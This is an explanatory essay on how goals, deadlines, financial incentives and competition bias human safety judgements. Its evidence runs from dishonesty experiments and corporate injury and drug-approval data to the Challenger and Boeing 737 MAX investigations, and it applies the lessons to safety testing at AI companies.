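Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, had 154 undergraduates play seven rounds of a word game. In each round, participants had one minute to make as many words as they could from a new set of seven letters. The researchers told one group to do their best and gave a second group a goal of nine words per round, set at the level of the top tenth of performers in a pilot study. A third group had the same goal and earned $2 each time they met it.

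The students then checked their own work with a Scrabble dictionary and ticked a box to say whether they had made at least nine valid words in each round. They put their workbooks and answer sheets in separate sealed boxes, and those offered a cash reward paid themselves from an envelope. The students believed nobody could compare their claims with their words. But a final round gave each student a different set of letters, which let the researchers match each student's claims to their words without knowing anyone's name.

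| Group | Students | Overstated their results at least once | Claimed nine words after making eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 57 | 10.5% | 4 of 27 rounds (15%) |
| Goal without money | 44 | 22.7% | 10 of 29 rounds (34%) |
| Goal with $2 per round | 53 | 30.2% | 16 of 33 rounds (48%) |

Most students reported honestly throughout, even with money at stake. Those who overstated their results tended to do it when they had nearly reached the goal. They averaged 7.5 valid words in the rounds they overstated and 5.0 in the rounds where they admitted missing the goal.

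The money had no significant effect beyond that of the goal. The evidence that a goal without money has an effect is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers used one-sided tests, which look for differences only in the predicted direction. The difference between 10.5% and 22.7% is just significant on such a test, but would not be on the stricter two-sided test that most psychologists use. *Motivated to disengage*, a later paper on goals and ethics, nevertheless argues that rewards do not fully explain why people with high goals misbehave, and emphasises their commitment to the goal instead. Schweitzer and his co-authors also measured commitment, and found that students who overstated their results were no more committed than the others.

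Schweitzer and his co-authors reasoned that students who were careless rather than lying would sometimes claim too little as well as too much. Students without a goal made both mistakes at about the same rate, while those with a goal erred mostly in their own favour. The researchers took this as evidence that many of the false claims were deliberate.

The comparison makes carelessness an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't separate lying from motivated reasoning. Students had to decide which of their own words were valid. A student who wrote nine words, one of them doubtful, could tick the box without opening the dictionary and sincerely believe that she had met the goal. A student who wrote only eight could hardly believe that, yet both would count as overstating.

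The students' behavior suggests that they needed some justification for taking the cash. They could have kept the full $14 without anyone knowing, as someone guided only by personal gain would have, but only one of them took money for a round that he or she admitted missing, and that was a single dollar.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but by luck did not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. The manager's ratings were similar after a near miss and a success, but significantly different after a failure. In a summary for *Management Insights* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley add that participants thought a manager more deserving of promotion after a near miss than after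 a failure, even though the decisions were the same.

In a second set of experiments, people who learned of earlier near misses chose a riskier option than people without that information. They felt safer, although they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the feeling comes from association and the estimate from applying rules, so one can change without the other.

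Some reassurance after a lucky escape is reasonable. Suppose an engineer thinks a type of release is equally likely to carry a 1% or a 10% risk of disaster, for an average of 5.5%. One release without a disaster should lower that average only to about 5.3%, and ten in a row should lower it to about 3.5%. But this calculation applies only if every release was uneventful. A near miss is evidence of danger, so the estimate may need to rise.

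People seem to underestimate later dangers when they interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, according to an abstract by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015). Organisations can also fail to record near misses. *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (BYU News, 2014) describes business professor Peter Madsen's study of two decades of unmanned NASA flights, in which staff were less likely to report near misses when NASA put less emphasis on safety.

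Even a person with no personal stake could grow too confident after several lucky escapes, so an AI company whose standards slip after a series of trouble-free releases may be making an honest mistake. Self-interest matters when employers reward results. If skipping a test carries a 10% risk of a visible failure, about nine out of ten managers who skip it will look like good managers who saved time. Their reputations improve, and their colleagues learn to imitate them.

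### Biased belief and knowing misreporting

The agents who privately misjudged a company's value and the students who claimed nine words after writing eight both gave false answers that suited someone. The agents had a biased belief, meaning a sincere judgement that their role had distorted, whereas a student who knew she had written only eight words was lying. The distinction matters because a penalty deters people only to the extent that they think they might incur it.

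Suppose a tester would gain $5,000 by finishing on time but pay a $100,000 penalty for passing a dangerous model. Based on the evidence, there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous. If she estimates this accurately, her expected penalty for passing it is $20,000, so she delays. If motivated reasoning has lowered her estimate to 2%, her expected penalty is only $2,000, so she passes it. The penalty would have to exceed $250,000 to stop her, compared with $25,000 for a tester who read the evidence accurately. If she were certain that the model was safe, no penalty would stop her.

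Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman make a similar objection to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which raised the criminal penalties for accounting fraud in the United States. They argue that such laws assume auditors know when they are biased. They add that a penalty is distant and uncertain, while the client's displeasure is immediate. An earlier paper, *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006), calls the process behind this bias "moral seduction" and says that professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them.

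Warnings that only tell people to be objective have a related weakness, because they don't say how large the bias is. The agents in the first negotiation experiment already knew they were biased, and rated their own bias at 4.6 on average on a scale from 0 to 10. They couldn't correct for it because they didn't know its size. A warning that gave the size and direction of the usual error might work better.

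Penalties can still help against biased belief, because a company that faces a large fine has a reason to take the judgement away from people with a stake in it, even if those people would not change their minds. Experiments on disclosure, auditors' pay and AI engineers test remedies of this kind directly.

People who avoid information fall between the two categories. The choosers who didn't click knew they weren't looking, but didn't know what they would have found. A penalty for causing harm might not trouble them much, since they could tell themselves harm was unlikely, but a penalty for failing to look would apply to something they knew they were doing. At an AI company, this would mean requiring a particular test and punishing failure to run it, whatever the test would have revealed.

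### Failed replications and a retraction

Some of the best-known findings on dishonesty have not held up. *The Dishonesty of Honest People* (Mazar, Amir and Ariely, 2008) proposed that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. In one experiment, participants first tried to recall either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read at school. They then solved number puzzles for money, and some could exaggerate their scores. Among those who could cheat, people who had recalled the commandments claimed an average of 1.45 fewer solved puzzles than those who had recalled books, apparently because the reminder made them more honest.

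Verschuere and colleagues (2018) coordinated 25 repetitions of this experiment in different laboratories, all following a plan published in advance. Their main analysis covered 19 of them, with 4,674 participants. People who could cheat claimed 0.11 more solved puzzles after recalling the commandments, which is the opposite of the predicted effect and too small to distinguish from zero. This is strong evidence that the reminder doesn't reduce cheating. It doesn't refute the broader idea that people limit their cheating to protect their self-image, which the untouched cash in the word experiment also supports.

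Shu and colleagues (2012) reported that people gave more honest answers when they signed a declaration at the top of a form instead of the bottom. Their evidence included a field study of car insurance customers who had reported their mileage. In 2020 all five authors and two colleagues published new experiments that found no such effect. In 2021 the research blog Data Colada showed that the mileage data were almost certainly fabricated. The distances driven were spread evenly between zero and 50,000 miles and then stopped abruptly, unlike real driving distances. The journal retracted the 2012 paper later that year.

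Both failures concern simple remedies. The evidence that some people misreport for profit is much stronger, largely because many researchers have used the same task. A participant rolls a die in private and earns more for reporting a higher number. Nobody can tell whether an individual lied, but if a large group reports far more sixes than chance would produce, some of its members almost certainly lied.

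*Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this type, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If a die roll paid $1 per spot, for example, honest reports would average $3.50 and everyone could claim $6, but the average claim would be about $4.10. Deliberate lying for profit is therefore common enough to matter, but most people lie less than they would if they cared only about money.

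A second large review, by Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig (2019), covered 565 experiments on dishonesty, including tasks with coins, dice and puzzles. They found substantial signs of publication bias, the tendency for studies with striking results to be published more often. They also found more dishonesty in laboratories than in the field. Both findings are reasons to expect somewhat smaller effects in a workplace than in the published experiments.

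Of the experiments on judgement, the one on avoiding information has the strongest support, because its main result has held up across thousands of participants. The seminary and negotiation experiments had far fewer participants, so their exact percentages deserve little weight.

### From a few dollars to a few million

The largest individual rewards in these experiments were around $15, while the median Anthropic employee may hold about $10 million in shares. It is mostly guesswork whether people with so much more to gain are more biased. Abeler and his co-authors found that lying hardly changed as the possible gain rose from a few cents to $50, but Gerlach and her co-authors list the size of the reward among the things that affect dishonesty. No experiment has offered rewards anywhere near $10 million, which is 200,000 times as much as $50.

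The small stakes in these experiments are less of a problem for everyday decisions about testing, where deadlines and targets probably matter more than the share price. They reproduce those pressures fairly well. The agents on a fixed fee were biased even though they had no financial reason to be, and hurry changed the behaviour of students who had no money at stake. The argument is weaker for a chief executive, who can move the company's share price with a single decision.

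Expertise doesn't seem to protect much against bias. The auditors' years of experience didn't affect their answers, and the NASA staff judged near misses much as the students did. Carnegie Mellon University describes research, prompted by objections to a real hospital policy, on how professionals judge conflict-of-interest policies. The researchers also found signs of motivated bias, and the pattern was stronger among financial planners. Training might still help when the evidence is clear. The auditors' cases had no agreed answer, which left plenty of room for bias, yet the auditors rejected the proposed accounts about three-quarters of the time.

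AI testing leaves similar room for self-interest, because deciding whether a low score reflects the model or the test often requires judgement. A score far above the company's limit would be much harder to dismiss.

Other features of company life could make the effects smaller. The students in the word experiment believed nobody could check their claims, but at a company a colleague can often rerun a test. Schweitzer and his co-authors expect goals to do less damage where other people can see the work. Engineers may also take more care over a possible catastrophe than over whether a stranger receives $1 or $5.

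Bias is probably stronger in companies than in these experiments because of the time people spend there and the colleagues they work with. The participants held their roles for an hour at most, whereas employees spend years among people who want the same product to launch. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* points out that biased beliefs are much easier to maintain when all of one's peers share them. The experiments also test each person's judgement only once, so they can't capture how small biases add up from one layer of a company to the next.

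People who think advanced AI is unacceptably dangerous are less likely to join a company that builds it and more likely to leave. If the company's staff are more optimistic than outside experts, part of the difference may come from who chose to work there rather than from the effect of pay or deadlines on their judgement. The experiments assign roles at random, so they can isolate the effect of a role, but they can't show how much of the optimism inside a real company comes from that effect.

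## Safety records of companies under financial and time pressure

Researchers can't randomly put companies under pressure, as they can with students in a laboratory, so they find a date or a number that puts some organisations under more pressure than others, such as a legal deadline or a profit forecast. They then compare the safety records of organisations close to it with those of the rest. Unlike the laboratory studies, these comparisons involve experienced people and real injuries. However, organisations close to the deadline or forecast may also differ from the others in ways unrelated to pressure.

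### Firms that just meet their forecasts

Stock analysts forecast listed companies' quarterly earnings per share, and investors may punish even a narrow miss. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) used these forecasts to study workplace injuries. Their summary for CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), gives the example of eBay, whose share price fell 22% after it missed a forecast by one cent. A manager who expects to fall a cent short therefore has a strong reason to cut training or make staff work faster.

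Caskey and Ozel used injury reports that the American workplace safety regulator collected from individual factories, warehouses and other sites between 2002 and 2011. They matched each site to its parent company, which gave them more than 35,000 yearly records from 868 firms, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. They then sorted the firms into four groups: those that beat the earnings forecast by more than two cents a share, those that met it or beat it by up to two cents, those that narrowly missed it, and those that missed it by a wide margin.

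The important firms are those that met the forecast or just beat it. A firm that beats its forecast by twenty cents probably didn't have to strain, and a firm that misses by twenty cents couldn't have closed the gap by cutting training. An unusually large share of the firms that hit the target or beat it by a cent probably did strain. The researchers never observe the pressure directly, but they can infer from the margin which firms most likely felt it and acted on it.

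The median site had 4.24 injuries per 100 employees in the group of firms that just met their forecasts, compared with 3.69 in the other three groups. After allowing for other differences between firms, Caskey and Ozel estimated that injury rates were 5% to 15% higher in the first group, depending on the analysis.

The main confounder is demand. A firm with an unexpected rush of orders may make its staff work longer, injure more of them and reach its forecast, even if no manager thought about the forecast. Caskey and Ozel found that injuries at these firms rose with output per employee, which is consistent with this explanation. But injuries also rose when the firms made unusual cuts to discretionary spending, which a rush of orders explains less well. The spending evidence is indirect because companies don't publish what they spend on safety.

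Pressure seems to harm workers less where injuries cost the company more. Among firms that just met their forecasts, injury rates were more than 6% lower at sites with a large union presence and 4.8% lower in states where employers pay high premiums for injury insurance. Rates were also lower at firms that relied on government contracts, which a firm with a poor safety record can lose.

Other researchers have since grouped firms the same way to study other harms. UCLA Anderson Review lists studies in which firms that just met their forecasts were nearly 14% more likely to underpay their staff illegally and released 15% more toxic substances.

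Yet the analysts who make the forecasts may also make companies safer. Bradley, Mao and Zhang, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found fewer injuries at firms that more analysts follow. These firms also invested more in safety and more often put safety clauses in their chief executives' contracts. Large firms attract more analysts and may be safer for other reasons, although Bradley and colleagues tried to rule these out. Both findings could be true, since a company that many analysts follow could be safer in general and still cut corners on safety when it is about to miss a forecast.

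Firms with debt or cash shortages tend to have more injuries, according to research cited by UCLA Anderson Review, though bad management could cause both the money problems and the injuries. McManus and Schaur partly avoid this problem in *The Effects of Import Competition on Worker Health* by studying foreign competition, because a badly run American factory doesn't cause Chinese exports to grow. They found that the growth in Chinese imports between 1996 and 2007 raised injury rates in competing American industries, particularly at smaller sites.

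Pressure from owners can also improve safety. Listed companies improved their safety records in the two years after private-equity firms bought them. The companies no longer had to meet quarterly forecasts, and their new owners wanted a clean record to show future buyers.

### Drug reviews finished just before a deadline

Deadlines can also affect people who earn nothing from the decision. Under targets that followed a 1992 law, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to review most new drugs within ten months and priority drugs within six. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that approvals bunched just before these deadlines and that the drugs approved then were more likely to have safety problems later (described in Cohen, Gurun and Li, *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, 2020). The main confounder is the difficulty of the case. Reviewers may decide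 easy cases early and take until the deadline to decide on risky drugs, and those drugs would cause more harm even if nobody rushed.

Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple challenged the finding in the same journal later that year. Nardinelli and Lanthier then joined other FDA officials in a 2017 study of more than 200 drugs. According to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, the officials found that approval close to the deadline did not predict whether a drug would later be withdrawn or receive a boxed warning, the most serious warning on a drug label. But only 11 of the drugs were withdrawn and 30 received boxed warnings, so the study could easily have missed a doubling of the risk of withdrawal. The officials also had a conflict of interest, because they were studying whether their own agency had rushed approvals.

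Downing and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion after studying 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Brennan (2017) reports in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* that drugs approved near the deadline had significantly more safety problems. The researchers counted 123 safety events, partly because they included the FDA's public safety announcements as well. More events make a real difference easier to detect, but an announcement is a weaker sign of harm than a withdrawal. It is therefore plausible, but not settled, that the legal deadlines affect safety.

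Cohen and colleagues found that drug approvals cluster at the end of the calendar year, even though it isn't a legal deadline. Regulators have no calendar-year quota, and the FDA's own reporting year ends in September. December accounted for 15% of American approvals and 21% of those in Europe and Asia, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly across the year. Approvals also jumped in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States, but not in other countries.

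Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than drugs approved at other times. The European estimate is more precise, with a plausible range of about 6% to 32%, compared with roughly zero to 50% for the American estimate.

Cohen and colleagues also tested several innocent explanations. Popular drugs get more reports of adverse effects because more people take them, but the American result held after the researchers adjusted for market size. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others. Companies might have timed their riskiest applications for a busy December, but drugs due for a decision that month, based on when the companies applied, had no more adverse effects than others. Drugs actually approved in December did have more, and the excess was larger in years when regulators approved an unusually large share of drugs that month.

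The drug approval data are fairly good evidence that a deadline can affect safety even when nobody is paid to meet it, but weaker evidence of self-interest. Tired reviewers would make more mistakes without favouring approval or rejection, and since the data cover only approved drugs, nobody can check whether hurried reviewers also rejected more good drugs. Cohen and colleagues suspect a bias towards approval, because an agency can point to the number of drugs it approved this year, while the harm may take years to appear. Faster approval also helps some patients, but Cohen and colleagues had no way to measure that benefit.

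### Stock options and safety

A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. The holder gains if the share rises above that price but can let the option lapse if it doesn't. Boards have used options to get cautious chief executives to take more risks.

Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak of the University of Notre Dame studied 386 chief executives of FDA-regulated companies between 2004 and 2011. *Throwing caution to the wind* (Gilroy, 2015) reports that companies were more likely to recall a product the year after stock options made up a larger share of their chief executive's pay. An increase from 25% to 75% of pay raised the probability of a recall by 35%, according to a press article quoted in Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016). A 10% chance of a recall would therefore become 13.5%. The link was weaker for long-serving chief executives and almost absent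 for founders.

A board that wants many new products may choose to pay executives in stock options, and new products probably lead to more recalls whoever is in charge. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of danger, because a careful company may recall a product that a careless one would leave on the shelves.

Chircop, Tarsalewska and Trzeciakiewicz (2024) studied how chief executives' incentives to take risks relate to violations of labour and safety law. They measured the incentive by how much an executive gains when the share price becomes more volatile. In 17,831 yearly records from 1,916 firms, an increase of one standard deviation in this measure was associated with 6.7% more violations, according to the American Accounting Association's *CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct*. The researchers also used a 2005 accounting rule that made American companies record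 stock options as an expense, which led many to grant fewer of them. *Are CEOs Encouraged to Take Too Much Risk?*, the researchers' 2020 summary for CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that misconduct became rarer and less severe after the rule changed.

Options for ordinary employees seem to have the opposite effect. O'Sullivan, Veeraraghavan and Zolotoy (2025) used the same accounting change and found that such options lead to fewer injuries, apparently because staff stay longer and cooperate more. Many firms probably cut both kinds of option at once, so each group of researchers had to separate the two effects. If both findings are right, equity's effect on safety depends on who holds it and who gets hurt. A factory worker with options is also protecting herself from injury, whereas an AI tester's mistake would mostly harm people outside the company.

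Employees with older Anthropic options can buy shares at an average price of $2.91, far below the $83 offer price. If the share price halved from $83, their options would lose slightly more than half their value, so these employees have about as much reason to fear a fall as ordinary shareholders. An employee granted options today at today's price would have much less reason for caution.

### Emissions testers with rivals nearby

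In New York State, private garages test car emissions for the government at a fixed price. A garage that fails a car may lose the driver as a customer, a risk drug regulators don't face when they reject a drug. Drivers whose cars fail are 11% less likely to return the following year, and the garage may also lose repair work worth far more than the test. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 sites to see whether garages with more rivals nearby passed more cars.

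Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so that increase means about one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead.

Bennett and colleagues checked whether garages with more competitors nearby pass more cars because the cars they test are cleaner. They allowed for each car's model, age and mileage, and also looked at sites that test only their owner's vehicles, such as those run by police forces and universities. These sites have no customers to lose, and their pass rates didn't rise with the number of garages nearby. Competition also had little effect on the results of cars from 2001 onwards, which took a test that was harder to manipulate.

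The effect in New York is small, but a newer study from Chile suggests that competition can do much more damage. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) uses data from over 15 million inspections and 13 local markets where the government added a testing company. When a rival entered, the share of cars that passed the emissions test at existing stations rose from 90% to about 95%, so the rejection rate roughly halved. Air pollution rose by about 20%.

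Most of the effect appeared when a single company lost its monopoly, and further rivals added little. New York garages already faced plenty of competition, so one more made hardly any difference. Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, where several companies compete, and also found almost no effect, despite clear signs of cheating. By the same logic, an AI company with several close rivals may not become much more careless when another arrives. But a company that can choose between two third-party auditors may get much more lenient treatment than one that has only one available.

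When a rival entered, stations passed more cars on the safety test too, but the rival's entry had no detectable effect on road accidents. One explanation is that drivers have their own reasons to repair bad brakes, but less reason to fix their exhaust, which mostly other people breathe. Accidents also have so many causes that a small effect would be hard to find.

The distribution of test results can also reveal manipulation. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* found that the number of car emissions results dropped abruptly just above the legal limit. When the state tightened the limit, over half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. A similar cluster of AI model scores just below a company's threshold for extra safeguards would be a warning sign, even if each score looked reasonable on its own.

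### What the decision-makers believed

These records remove two of the main doubts about the laboratory experiments, which mostly involved students and stakes of a few dollars. The managers had careers to protect, the drug reviewers were specialists, and their decisions affected people's health. But researchers can only guess what the managers and reviewers believed.

Caskey and Ozel think that managers who are close to a target may overlook safety because they have the target in mind more than a remote chance of injury. In an article on the same study, Magelssen (2017) describes managers who "may risk damaging the health and safety of workers to please investors", which sounds more deliberate. The data fit both descriptions. Managers may cause fewer injuries in states with expensive insurance because they weigh the cost, as an amoral calculator would, or because the expense reminds them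 to think about safety.

The garages offer better evidence of deliberate rule-breaking. To pass a faulty car, a mechanic can erase its stored fault codes just before the test or plug the equipment into a different car, and a mechanic who switches cars can hardly be unaware of cheating. But the motive was rarely a personal payment. Inspectors earned hourly wages, undercover investigators found few bribes, and inspectors who changed jobs adopted the pass rates of their new workplace. They seem to have done what their employer's business required, much as agents paid a fixed fee in the negotiation experiments favoured their clients.

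All of these methods need many comparable decisions. Suppose an ordinary AI release had a 10% chance of leading to a serious incident and a rushed one had a 12% chance. Researchers would need almost 4,000 releases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AI companies have released far fewer frontier models than that, so most of the evidence about their decisions has to come from individual cases.

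## Accident investigations: Challenger and the Boeing 737 MAX

Accident investigators study one decision at a time, but they can demand internal documents and question the people involved. This sometimes lets them learn what those people believed, which statistics on injuries or drug approvals can't show. Investigations of the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 produced some of the fullest records of this kind.

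### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas, the second as a backup to the first. Morton Thiokol built the boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, and neither organisation expected hot gas to touch the rings, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986).

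On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into an O-ring. Managers left this out of the top-level review before the next flight. In December 1982, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center accepted that the second O-ring might stop working as pressure rose, which meant a single failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, but officials waived the rule three months later, a week before a launch.

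After further damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring. A ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a laboratory test, and NASA kept flying with that margin of about 5%. In April 1985, a ring in a different type of joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, so only the backup held. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, placed a formal constraint on launches and then waived it for each of the next six flights.

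The standard had slipped from allowing no damage, to allowing damage below a calculated limit, to allowing damage beyond that limit if there was an explanation. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, called this "a kind of Russian roulette", because each safe landing became a reason to accept the risk again. Participants in the near-miss experiments similarly became more willing to take risks.

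Some engineers at Thiokol objected. In July 1985, Roger Boisjoly warned management in writing that a failed joint could cost lives. In October, his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report with the word "HELP!" and complained that the team working on the seals was constantly delayed. Two months later, Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although nobody had solved it. Brian Russell, who drafted the request, later said he did so "because I was asked to do it."

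### The night before the launch

On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at launch the next morning. On the coldest earlier launch, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had leaked past the first ring in several joints. Cold rubber is stiff and slow to spring back into a gap. In Thiokol's bench tests, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal, while one at 75°F lost contact for 2.4 seconds. A ring at 50°F had not regained contact after ten minutes.

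In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the rings were at 53°F or warmer. George Hardy, a senior official at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch over the contractor's objection. Mulloy later testified that he had seen it as a new launch rule, invented on the eve of a launch after 24 successful flights, and that he had thought it might ground the shuttle until April. Boisjoly couldn't put a number on the danger, and someone pointed out that a launch at 75°F had also left soot behind a ring.

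Thiokol's staff left the call for a planned five-minute discussion that lasted about thirty minutes. According to Boisjoly, no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then decided to recommend the launch.

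Lund told the Presidential Commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that the boosters were ready. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". If engineers must prove danger to delay a launch, it goes ahead on ambiguous evidence that would have delayed it if they had to prove safety instead.

A better analysis might have met even the second standard. The managers compared only flights on which rings had been damaged. Those flights had launched at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, so temperature did not seem to matter. The commission added the flights without damage and found that rings had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

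A change in leak testing explains part of that pattern. From 1984, NASA tested these joints at a higher pressure, which blew holes in the protective putty, and all four cold flights came after the change. But among the 15 flights whose joints were tested at the higher pressure, damage occurred on all four cold flights and only two of the 11 warm ones. If temperature made no difference, a split that extreme would occur about one time in 90.

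The officials who gave final approval heard none of this. At about 11:30 that night, Mulloy spoke to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager, about bad weather where ships would recover the boosters. Mulloy didn't mention the argument about the O-rings, which he considered settled at his own level. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

### Vaughan's explanation

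Many people concluded that NASA's managers were amoral calculators. The agency had told Congress that the shuttle would largely pay for itself by carrying commercial satellites, so delays cost money, and the managers seemed to have knowingly broken rules about reporting safety concerns. The sociologist Diane Vaughan rejects this explanation in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998). Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* quotes her as saying that the disaster first looked like a typical case of misconduct. After studying NASA's records and rules, she concluded that it was a "mistake, not misconduct".

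In her account, deviance became normal among the engineers and managers who worked on the boosters. They expected a new, reusable vehicle to return with some damage. Most flights showed none, and when one did, the group found a local cause, fixed it and calculated that the remaining risk was acceptable. Each approval became the starting point for the next. Concern about cost and schedule discouraged them from pausing for long to run tests, and following every procedure reassured them that their conclusions were sound.

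Outsiders had little chance of correcting them. The shuttle had 60 million parts, so senior reviewers relied on summaries from the people whose work they were reviewing. In February 1985, an 18-page analysis of O-ring damage raised low temperature as a concern, but the one-page version for the top-level review omitted it.

The best evidence for Vaughan's view is what people expected to happen. All but one of Thiokol's engineers left the teleconference thinking the cold would cause more damage but not a catastrophe. While Thiokol's staff conferred with their line muted, people at the other two sites expected Thiokol to stop the launch.

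Her claim that managers broke no rules is harder to accept. The Presidential Commission found that NASA's procedures required staff to report launch constraints to Aldrich's level, and that Mulloy's constraint apparently never reached that level. That alone doesn't make Mulloy an amoral calculator. He testified that everyone knew about the O-ring concerns, and although he was wrong, he may have believed it.

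Vaughan's contrast between mistake and misconduct also leaves out ordinary self-interest, which can cause a mistake. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position "to accommodate a major customer". The managers had the same evidence as the engineers, but they were responsible for keeping the customer happy, and they reached the answer the customer wanted. The comparison is imperfect, since managers and engineers also differ in technical knowledge, and Mason denied that NASA's remarks had much effect on him. Still, the reversal is better evidence of self-interest than the earlier approvals, which could easily have been honest errors that became habit.

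Vaughan doubts that the threat of punishment does much to prevent such disasters. She cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct in public bodies, only two of which showed a careful weighing of costs and benefits. But people can knowingly break a rule without such weighing, so those involved in the other 15 cases may still have known they were breaking rules.

### Four mechanisms

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies are gradually accepting departures from safe practice, as NASA did. They take four mechanisms from research on organisational failure and illustrate them with *Challenger*, the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX.

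| Mechanism | Meaning | Example from an accident | Claimed equivalent at AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Safety work looks like an obstacle, and people who urge caution have to prove their case | A shuttle launch that had already slipped several times | Competition between companies and between the United States and China |
| False assurance from past success | People treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety | Shuttles that landed safely with damaged O-rings | Good test scores and earlier releases without a catastrophe |
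| Structural secrecy | Hierarchy and the division of labour keep safety information from decision-makers | Reactor operators who handled faults informally without reporting them | Safety staff who work apart from product teams and leaders |
| Erosion of independent oversight | A regulator and an industry grow so cooperative that oversight loses its independence | Boeing employees who did certification work for the regulator | Companies that write, apply and enforce their own safety frameworks |

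### The 737 MAX

According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus's A320neo, and competitive pressure led it to cut costs and hold to its production schedule. Modifying the existing 737 was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft, and it could spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators.

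The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically. According to Barkett and colleagues, engineers first meant MCAS to act only in rare situations when the nose was pointing steeply upwards. During development they gave it more authority and made it rely on a single sensor, so one faulty reading could set it off. Somebody assessed the result of each change as acceptable.

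In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed 157. In both cases, MCAS had repeatedly forced the nose down because of faulty sensor data.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, but Boeing employees acting as the agency's representatives did much of the safety analysis, despite their conflict of interest. FAA managers also overruled some of their engineers who raised concerns. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its management and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It also reports that the aircraft's chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding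 it, which suggests that structural secrecy can affect even the people in charge.

### Concealment at Boeing

Boeing's failures involved deception as well as gradual drift. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that the House investigation found Boeing "withheld crucial information" from the FAA, airlines and pilots, and concealed the existence of MCAS from pilots. The House committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republican members called it partisan. But in a January 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged one of them with fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

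Barkett and colleagues do not mention the concealment in their account of the crashes, although it is the evidence that fits their theory worst. They stress that the normalisation of deviance "does not require villains", but someone who hides a fact from a regulator usually knows the regulator would want to hear it.

However, an employee could have hidden MCAS without expecting a crash. They could have sincerely believed that the software was safe, considered extra pilot training an expensive formality, and misled the FAA to avoid it. Self-interest would then have distorted their belief about safety, but they would still have deceived the FAA deliberately. A penalty for deceiving the regulator could have deterred such an employee even if a penalty for causing a crash could not, and the FAA would then have had a chance to correct their belief.

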